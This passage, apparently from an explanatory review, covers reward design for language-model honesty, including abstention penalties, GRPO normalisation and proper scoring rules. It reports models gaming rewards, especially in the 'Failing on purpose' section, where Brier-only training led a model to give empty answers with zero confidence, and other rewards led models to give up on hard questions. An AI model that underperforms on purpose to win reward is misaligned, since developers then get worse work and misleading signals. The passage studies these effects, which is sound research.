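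One participant, the reporter, saw the shell and reported its color. Another, the evaluator, saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, so reporters wanted to look well informed. They could choose in advance to report the color truthfully or to always say "blue".

Everyone knew how common blue cores were. In some rounds they made up 60% of the balls and in others 80%. This changes what an orange shell implies:

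- With 60% blue cores, a reporter who sees an orange shell should think the core is orange with probability 67%. Reporting "orange" will probably look right.
- With 80% blue cores, the same reporter should think the core is still blue with probability 57%. Reporting "orange" will probably look wrong, so the reporter gains by saying "blue".

The main experiment had 94 participants and 64 rounds. Once participants had some experience, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were. The direction of this change matches the theory, but about half of the choices were untruthful even when truth-telling could have been stable. About 41% of reporters mostly hid orange shells in both conditions, 30% were mostly truthful in both, and only 15% switched between hiding and truthfulness in the way the theory predicts.

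Meloso and colleagues also replaced the human evaluators with a program that always treated the report as true. Truthful choices rose to about 66% when 60% of the cores were blue, but barely changed when 80% were. Some reporters had apparently been hiding evidence because they couldn't tell how a human evaluator would treat it. Truthfulness did not improve with a program that started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience.

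When 80% of cores are blue, "blue" is also the reporter's best guess about the core after seeing an orange shell, so a reward for naming the core's color would have led to the same answer. Either way, the reader never learns that the shell was orange, which could have been useful combined with other evidence. Rewarding accuracy can't get the reporter to convey how strong the evidence is if the only allowed answers are "blue" and "orange".

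### What carries over to training a language model

The reputational theory applies only when someone uses the forecast and the outcome to infer how good the forecaster is. A plain outcome-verified reward involves no such inference. If a model forecasts growth and its reward depends only on squared error, 4 scores better than 3, as the table above shows. The same is true if the reward is 1 for any figure within half a point of the outcome, because 4 is at the peak of the model's probability distribution. Such rewards give the model no reputational reason to report a figure other than its best estimate. If it can choose what to claim, it still has a separate incentive to make vaguer claims.

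The human evidence on herding is a poor guide to training with a fixed scoring rule, because forecasters and models may stay near the consensus for different reasons. An economist may do so to protect a career, while a model trained with a squared-error reward might do so because it has little evidence of its own or has not yet learned to use what it has.

GRPO resembles a contest in that it scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, and a right answer gains more when fewer of the others are right. But GRPO also penalizes a wrong answer more when most of the others are right, whereas a losing entry in a contest gets nothing. The table shows how much this difference matters. It gives the average result for each answer over many questions like the one about high or low growth, where "high" is right 60% of the time.

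| Answers in the group | Contest prize for "high" | Contest prize for "low" | GRPO advantage for "high" | GRPO advantage for "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 "high", 1 "low" | 0.09 | 0.40 | +0.08 | −0.53 |
| 5 "high", 3 "low" | 0.12 | 0.13 | +0.15 | −0.26 |

In the contest, "low" is the better choice until three of the eight forecasters choose it. GRPO makes "low" less likely in both rows. With two possible answers, an answer loses as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right, however the group splits, so the more probable answer always gains on average. Comparison within the group therefore doesn't reward the model for departing from its own best guess.

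Unlike rival forecasters, the answers in a group also have no separate interests or private information. They come from one model with one prompt, and training adjusts the parameters they share. Rewarding only the best answer in each group would be much closer to a real contest, because the model would then get more reward by spreading its answers out.

Reputation can matter again when the reward comes from a learned judge, such as a second language model that rates how expert an answer seems. The judge then has the role of the market. If it scores surprising forecasts lower, as signs of poor evidence, training will favor forecasts closer to the conventional view. This can happen even if the model doesn't care about its reputation, because training strengthens whatever the judge scores highly.

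The pull towards the conventional view could be even stronger if the judge never sees the outcome. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasters who cared only about reputation would then always repeat the public expectation. In their model, private evidence is valuable to the forecaster only because the forecast is later checked against the facts. A judge could also have the opposite bias and take boldness as a sign of expertise, and a language model rewarded by that judge would learn to exaggerate. Which of these happens depends on what the particular judge has learned to associate with competence, so we can't predict it from the theory alone.

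The result also depends on whether the judge changes during training. A fixed judge that accepts answers as stated resembles the market that assumes honesty, so a model could keep getting a higher reward by reporting 3 when its evidence supports 4. If developers retrain the judge to allow for shading, it becomes more like the market that expects shading. The theory then predicts forecasts that are right on average but show only the direction of the evidence.

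## Rewards that allow "I don't know": penalties and confidence thresholds

When a question has one accepted answer, a vaguer claim earns nothing, so a model can be cautious only by abstaining. Whether abstaining makes sense depends on the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". If the last two both earn zero, guessing is always the better choice.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a model's best guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero. If there are finitely many possible answers, the model must assign at least one of them some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a positive expected score. A model that has no information about someone's birthday can still expect about 1/365 of a point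 for naming a date. The paper's 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compares this to an exam that gives no credit for blanks. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday, despite being told to answer only if it knew.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so benchmarks can encourage guessing even when the training reward doesn't. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know". It might give that answer 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

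They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first two rows, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, because o4-mini got only 20.2% right.

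The last two rows also give a rough test of whether GPT-5-mini was too timid. When told to guess, it answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only about 6 points. The guesses it had withheld were therefore right less than a tenth of the time, so few readers would have wanted them.

### How a penalty sets a threshold

The usual remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected reward for answering is

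q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is greater than zero, the reward for abstaining, when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. The table gives this threshold for four penalties, along with the expected reward for answering at two confidence levels.

| Penalty λ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected reward at 60% confidence | Expected reward at 95% confidence |
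|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 |

A reward for abstaining can set the same confidence threshold as a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues note that deducting 3 points for an error is equivalent to deducting nothing and giving three quarters of a point for "I don't know". In both cases, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% confident.

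If abstaining earns a full point, the confidence threshold reaches 100%. "I don't know" then earns as much as a right answer and carries no risk, so even a model that is certain gains nothing by answering. The contradiction check that Chen, Asai and colleagues tested has this property. With such a reward, something else, such as the KL penalty, has to keep the model answering.

The penalty that discourages bluffing on a fixed question also strengthens the incentive to be vague when a model can choose how precise to be. Suppose the model is 60% sure of the full date of the bridge's collapse and 90% sure of the year, and the checker accepts either. Giving only the year raises the expected reward by 0.3 × (1 + λ), which is 0.3 with no penalty, 0.6 with a penalty of 1 and 3.0 with a penalty of 9.

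### What models do when they know the penalty

A model can adjust to a penalty only if it has some information about what the penalty is. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule alongside the question. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

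With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But on these questions they still tended to answer too often, even though the instructions stated the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative average at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

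The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice, and if the answers disagree, the system replaces them with "I don't know". For GPT-5 without a stated rubric, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

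Models do seem to have a sense of confidence that such incentives can work on. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four somewhat older models, including GPT-4o, 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they would abstain in the second far better than other factors, such as the question's topic. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed the internal signal of confidence directly, and the model abstained less when they strengthened it and more when they weakened it.

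### Training with three rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with the simplest version of this reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and had a language model judge the answers.

GRPO turns these rewards into a 50% threshold without the model having to state its confidence. In a group of answers to the same question, "I don't know" gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In the earlier example of eight answers to the bridge question, a binary reward gave "I don't know" an advantage of −0.77. If the vague answer counts as wrong, the three-valued reward gives it +0.13, so training makes "I don't know" slightly more likely. With four right dates and three wrong answers, the advantage would be −0.13.

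The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieved documents. Besides the standard design, Wei and colleagues tried a small penalty and a small reward for abstaining. Their binary reward gave −1 to both errors and abstentions.

| Training | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
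| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstentions. The standard three-valued reward led to half as many wrong answers as the binary reward, while the share of right answers was less than 4 points lower. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward said "I don't know" 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time.

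Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the answers lost were therefore right, which is roughly what one would expect when the confidence threshold for answering moves from 50% to 75%, though Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention. The more cautious model scores worse on their main measure because that measure uses the same values as the standard reward. If an abstention were worth half as much as a right answer, the cautious model would score higher, by about 52 to 49. Whether withholding an answer that is 63% likely to be right is too timid depends on how much an error would harm the user.

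Two other results are much clearer cases of timidity. In one run, Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based checker. The model stopped giving right answers and abstained about 96% of the time. They attribute this to the checker's inability to recognize partly correct answers and finer distinctions. The threshold formula shows how such a checker could cause a collapse. If the checker accepts only a share s of right answers, an answer that is right with probability q passes with probability s × q. With a penalty of 1, answering is better than abstaining only if s × q exceeds 50%. A checker that rejects half of all right answers therefore makes abstaining at least as good as answering, even for a model that is certain.

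The other case involves R-Tuning, which teaches models to abstain through examples instead of a reward. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, trained the model to answer "I don't know". The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, although the original model could solve 83.0% of them. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

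### What a threshold leaves out

A model trained with a penalty of 1 should answer whether it is 51% or 99% sure. If it states both answers equally plainly, the reader can't tell a near coin flip from near certainty. Similarly, "I don't know" may hide a guess with a 49% chance of being right or one with a 1% chance. To convey these differences, the model has to state a probability. One way to score that probability is to average the threshold reward over all possible thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model both to give probabilities and to abstain when they fall below a level the user has chosen.

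A fixed penalty also makes the model equally cautious for every user. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of an elevator. Someone playing a trivia game may welcome an answer with a 30% chance of being right, while an engineer checking the elevator would rather have no answer than one that is only 90% reliable. A model trained with a penalty of 1 withholds answers that the trivia player would want and gives answers that are too unreliable for the engineer.

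Developers could train a separate model for each penalty, but one model that takes its threshold from the prompt would be more convenient. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, was meant to train such a model by varying the threshold from question to question, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to a detail of GRPO.

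### How GRPO loses the size of the penalty

The problem is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two different rewards, and a share ρ of its answers gets the higher one, the advantages are

higher reward: √((1 − ρ) / ρ)

lower reward: −√(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The penalty λ appears in neither formula because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. A larger penalty widens the gap between the two rewards and increases the standard deviation by the same factor. A group with three right and five wrong answers gives the same advantages, +1.29 and −0.77, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. λ affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

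Suppose one group has four right answers and four abstentions, and another has four wrong answers and four abstentions. Training on the first group makes the model less likely to abstain, and training on the second makes it more likely. The table gives the advantage of "I don't know" in each group.

| Target accuracy | Penalty λ | With division: right group / wrong group | Without division: right group / wrong group |
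|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −1 / +1 | −0.5 / +0.06 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 / +1 | −0.5 / +0.5 |
| 90% | 9 | −1 / +1 | −0.5 / +4.5 |

With the division, the effects of the two groups cancel out at every target, so training doesn't push the model to treat a 10% target differently from a 90% target. Without it, the overall effect favors answering at 10% and abstaining at 90%.

RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, therefore leaves out the division and only subtracts the mean. Without the division, questions with high targets can dominate training and make it unstable, because the penalty for a target p is p / (1 − p), which is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at 99%. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ, which shrinks them at high targets but leaves the threshold unchanged because all three are scaled equally. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model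 gets a strong signal early on and more stable updates later.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 examples, half mathematics problems and half factual questions, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a binary reward, with TruthRL's reward or with the earlier method barely responded to the target. RLEC also stopped responding to the target when He and colleagues put the division back into it.

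An accuracy of 81% is still below a 90% target, and the model missed its targets by the most on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, another set of short factual questions, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target, hardly better than the 39 points for ordinary binary training. He and colleagues also scored the model, with a right answer earning 1 − p, an error losing p and an abstention earning nothing. The model averaged −0.11 on SimpleQA Verified, so it would have done better by always abstaining. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, scored −0.13.

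The larger model did much better on competition mathematics, where it had no average shortfall. He and colleagues suggest that errors on factual questions more often come from missing knowledge, which gives the model less information for judging which questions it can answer. A reward can give the model a reason to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but the model must still be able to recognize those cases.

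### Guessing and abstaining in today's models

The *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests both knowledge and the willingness to abstain. Its questions cover six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The best models scored only slightly above zero when the company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025.

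Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has 48, and its Claude Fable 5.1 has 46 and the highest accuracy, at 68%. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. It is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

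We can estimate from these figures how two of the leading models divide their answers and how they would score under other penalties.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| No answer or a partial answer | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | about 18 | about −130 |

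When Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three. In the same situation, Gemini 4 Carbon usually declines or answers only in part. So the leading models don't all fail in the same way, and which of these two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The scores for penalties of 3 and 9 may understate how well both models can do, since they could have abstained more if they had been given the higher penalties in advance.

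Newer models don't always become more cautious. On the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The shares of right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the overall score stayed the same. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the newer model would have scored lower.

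A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much either, because a model that never answers would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest, at 4%.

These scores also don't show whether the Gemini models are too timid. Gemini 4 Carbon is too timid if many of the guesses it withholds would be right, but not if most would be wrong. One could find out by repeating the test that Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5-mini, which was to tell the model to guess and count how many of the extra answers were right.

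## Scoring stated probabilities: what it repairs and how it is gamed

An answer such as "7 November 1940, 60% sure" is useful only if training rewards the model for saying 60% when its confidence is 60%. Most attempts to do this use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a factual question, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

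### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. If the event happens, the loss is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's statement has no effect on the first term on the right. The second is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the best expected score.

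The second term is also the penalty for shading a forecast. A forecaster whose evidence supports 85% but who says 65% adds 0.2², or 0.04, to an expected loss of about 0.13. Saying 80% would add only 0.0025, so the penalty is much larger for large distortions than for small ones.

Some natural alternatives don't reward honesty. Suppose the forecaster gets a reward of 1 for being on the right side of 50%. If the forecaster believes an event is 85% likely, the expected reward is 0.85 for saying 51%, 85% or 99%, so neither timidity nor exaggeration lowers it. Scoring the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, is worse because it rewards exaggeration. The same forecaster's expected penalty is 0.255 for saying 85% but only 0.15 for saying 100%.

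A scoring rule is proper if an honest report scores, on average, at least as well as any other report, and strictly proper if it scores better than every other report. The Brier score is strictly proper, the right-side-of-50% rule is only proper, and the plain difference is neither.

### What a calibration check misses

Suppose half of all events have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so that half of them happen overall. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who reports each event's true probability scores 0.09.

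In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. One groups the forecasts by the probability stated, and then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events in that group that happened. Lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. Higher is better.
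- Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall share of events that happened. It is the same for every forecaster who faces the same events, and here it is 0.25.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number every time | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Informed and honest | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Informed but shading | 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
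| Informed but overconfident | 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Timidity can therefore worsen either part of the score. A forecaster who says 70% instead of 90% still separates likely events from unlikely ones, and a reader who notices the habit can correct for it. A forecaster who says 50% every time loses that information, and no reader can recover it. A calibration check would detect only the first problem, but the Brier score penalizes both.

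Under a Brier reward, a forecaster with evidence that separates the events scores better by using it, and one without such evidence does best by saying 50%. The reward therefore doesn't require knowing whether a forecaster with low resolution is timid or lacks that evidence.

### From many thresholds to one score

The threshold rewards for abstaining also lead to this score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reaches it this way because its first method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, had failed. The model abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. The researchers then had the model state a confidence q and used a simple rule to decide whether to answer or abstain.

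Imagine a crowd of users whose thresholds t are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with thresholds up to q see the answer, and the rest see "I don't know". A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so showing it beats abstaining exactly when p is above t. Averaged over the whole crowd, the reward is

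right answer: 2q − q²

wrong answer: −q²

This equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

The shading penalty is also the average loss to the crowd when a model misstates its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure but says 50%. Users with thresholds between 50% and 70% would have been better off with the answer, but they see "I don't know". Each of them loses 2(0.7 − t), where t is the user's threshold, and averaging these losses over the whole crowd gives 0.04, the square of the 20-point gap. Overstating confidence does similar harm by showing the answer to users who would have been better off without it.

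The crowd's thresholds don't have to be evenly spread. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that giving every threshold some positive weight produces a strictly proper score. They use the more common version of the threshold reward, in which an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Under this version, the Brier reward corresponds to a weight of 2(1 − t), so tolerant users count the most. Equal weights produce a harsher rule, under which a right answer scores q and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q). A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence then loses about 3.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier reward. Choosing a proper score therefore partly means choosing whose tolerance for error matters most.

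### Training with a Brier reward

Damani and colleagues use the same reward in a method they call RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

They prove that this reward encourages the model both to be honest about its confidence and to give its best answer. Honesty follows from the Brier score, since the first term doesn't depend on q. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right then has an expected reward of

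p − p(1 − p) = p²

Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both of the needed paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model had reason to be more certain on some questions than on others. It wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Training used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

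| Model on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Trained with binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten bands by confidence. The binary-trained model gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. The RLCR model used the whole range, and its accuracy was less than a percentage point lower.

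Most of this improvement is in reliability. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21 mainly because the model stopped claiming near-certainty, and much less because it told right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always said "62%" would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235, only a little worse than RLCR's. RLCR's model did learn to tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since its score in the last column is above the 0.50 that random confidence scores would get.

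The reward mattered far more than the instruction to reflect. When Damani and colleagues asked the binary-trained model to analyze its uncertainty in the same way, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. They also trained a model with a three-valued reward that gave half a point for abstaining. When they told this model not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. This would be expected if training with a single threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold.

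The benefits were smaller on six datasets not used in training, where the average calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the binary reward. They were also smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B model, for which RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination* reports a similar pattern for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with the same reward. On 100 very hard competition problems, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary binary training, and accuracy was slightly higher. On SimpleQA, whose factual questions are quite unlike the training problems, the model got only about 6% right. Its calibration error there was 0.46, much better than the 0.82 before training, but it was still far too confident in its answers.

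### Failing on purpose

RLCR has to reward right answers as well as calibration. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right would expect to lose p(1 − p) on each question. That loss is zero only if the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Being certain to be wrong is easier, because any model can give an obviously wrong answer and state a confidence of 0%, which is perfectly calibrated.

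Damani and colleagues tested this by further training the model they had already trained for accuracy, this time on the Brier score alone. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero. When they applied the new reward only to the part of the output that contained the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

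Tan and colleagues work out when a reward has this flaw. They describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. To avoid the flaw, the reward must be highest in expectation when a model states its true confidence, and an honest model's expected reward must never fall as its chance of being right rises. A proper score meets the second condition exactly when a right answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer stated the same way. The Brier score alone fails this condition because the right answer gets −1 and the wrong one gets 0.

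Adding a reward for right answers helps only if it is large enough compared with the confidence score. The table gives the expected reward of an honest model that tries its best. A model that fails on purpose with zero confidence gets 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | RLCR | RLCR with the Brier term doubled | Reward of 1 for a right answer plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
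| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The logarithmic score in the last column is another strictly proper rule. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so its penalty for a confident error has no limit.

Doubling the Brier term makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. More generally, if the Brier term has a weight k of more than 1, answering is worthwhile only when that chance exceeds 1 − 1/k, which is the same threshold as a penalty of k − 1 for each wrong answer. A developer who increases the weight to improve calibration therefore also adds a hidden incentive to abstain.

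Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each of these rewards. One of their datasets was their own version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. The number of missing paragraphs determines a question's difficulty.

| Reward | Accuracy, no needed paragraph missing | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
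| Right answers plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the Brier term doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easiest questions and more than half on the hardest. It gave up more often on harder questions, with answers such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. This could be hard for a developer to notice, because overall accuracy can still rise during training while the model stops attempting the hard questions.

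Doubling the term hardly changed accuracy on ordinary HotpotQA or on BigMath, a broad collection of mathematics problems. But on DeepMath-103K, a harder collection, the model gave up on every problem.

Tan and colleagues leave the reasons for further work, but one may be the accuracy of the model trained only for right answers. On BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, that model was right about two times in three, so even a model that can't tell which questions it will get right does better by answering everything than by giving up on everything. On DeepMath-103K, it was right only 39% to 53% of the time, depending on difficulty, so such a model does better by giving up on everything. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, reached high accuracy on DeepMath-103K and did not give up there. In HotpotQA, missing paragraphs are easy to notice, which would make it easier for a model to learn to give up selectively.

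Rewards that are safe in theory can still give a model little reason to attempt an answer. At a 10% chance of being right, the expected reward for an attempt is 0.01 under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under a binary reward for right answers only. When both paragraphs were missing, Qwen3-4B abstained 27% of the time before training, 25% after training with RLCR and 6% after training with the binary reward. Its accuracy on these questions was 18.9% with RLCR and 21.3% with the binary reward, so the RLCR model missed a few right answers by abstaining. A small Gemma 4 model, by contrast, abstained on 42% of the same questions before training and only 3% after training with RLCR.

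The logarithmic score doesn't always cause a collapse either. It did on a toy task that Damani and colleagues tried, in which the model sees up to five random draws and predicts the next. The model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while a model trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score was 59.5% accurate and showed no sign of deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues made the logarithmic score safe by reducing its weight to about 0.19 and not allowing confidences below about 0.5%. With those limits, giving up no longer earned more reward than trying at any confidence the model could state, and accuracy stayed close to that of binary training.

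### Rewards that lean towards caution or boldness

Strictly proper scores all give a model the highest expected reward for stating its true probability, but they can penalize misstated confidence differently. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how much expected reward it loses by stating 50% or 90% instead, under three of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested.

| Reward | Loss from saying 50% | Loss from saying 90% |
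|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Equal weight on all thresholds | 0.047 | 0.130 |
| One that leans towards overconfidence | 0.024 | 0.018 |

The second reward is the harsh rule from the crowd of users, which gives 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the reward almost three times as much as understating it by the same amount.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of its own chances will lean towards the mistake with the smaller penalty. An ideal forecaster would not do this. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 50% or 90% expects the same reward from every report as someone who is sure it is 70%, so both should say 70% under any strictly proper score. The lean can matter only if the model hasn't learned to find the best number, as is normal during training.

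In their experiments, confidence tended to shift in the expected direction. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence was 32 points above its accuracy when training rewarded only right answers. It was 18 points above under the reward that leaned most towards overconfidence, and between 4 points above and 4 points below under the milder rewards. The order wasn't perfect, because the reward with equal weight on all thresholds, which should lean most towards caution, left the model almost exactly calibrated.

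Caution also lowered accuracy on difficult problems. On the easiest third of the DeepMath-103K questions, the equal-weight rule led to 33% accuracy, compared with 51% for RLCR. Tan and colleagues propose that harsh penalties for overconfidence make training favor answers that state low confidence. Such answers are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from. If so, a reward can make a model worse at answering by making it timid too early, even though the best policy under that reward is accurate and honest.

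A model may also state low confidence because it misreads the scale. In a few runs, the stated confidence settled at about 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps, while accuracy improved. In one example, the model wrote that its answer came directly from one of the sources, then gave a confidence of 10. It had probably taken the scale to run from 0 to 10. Repeating the runs mostly removed the problem.

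### Safe claims still earn more

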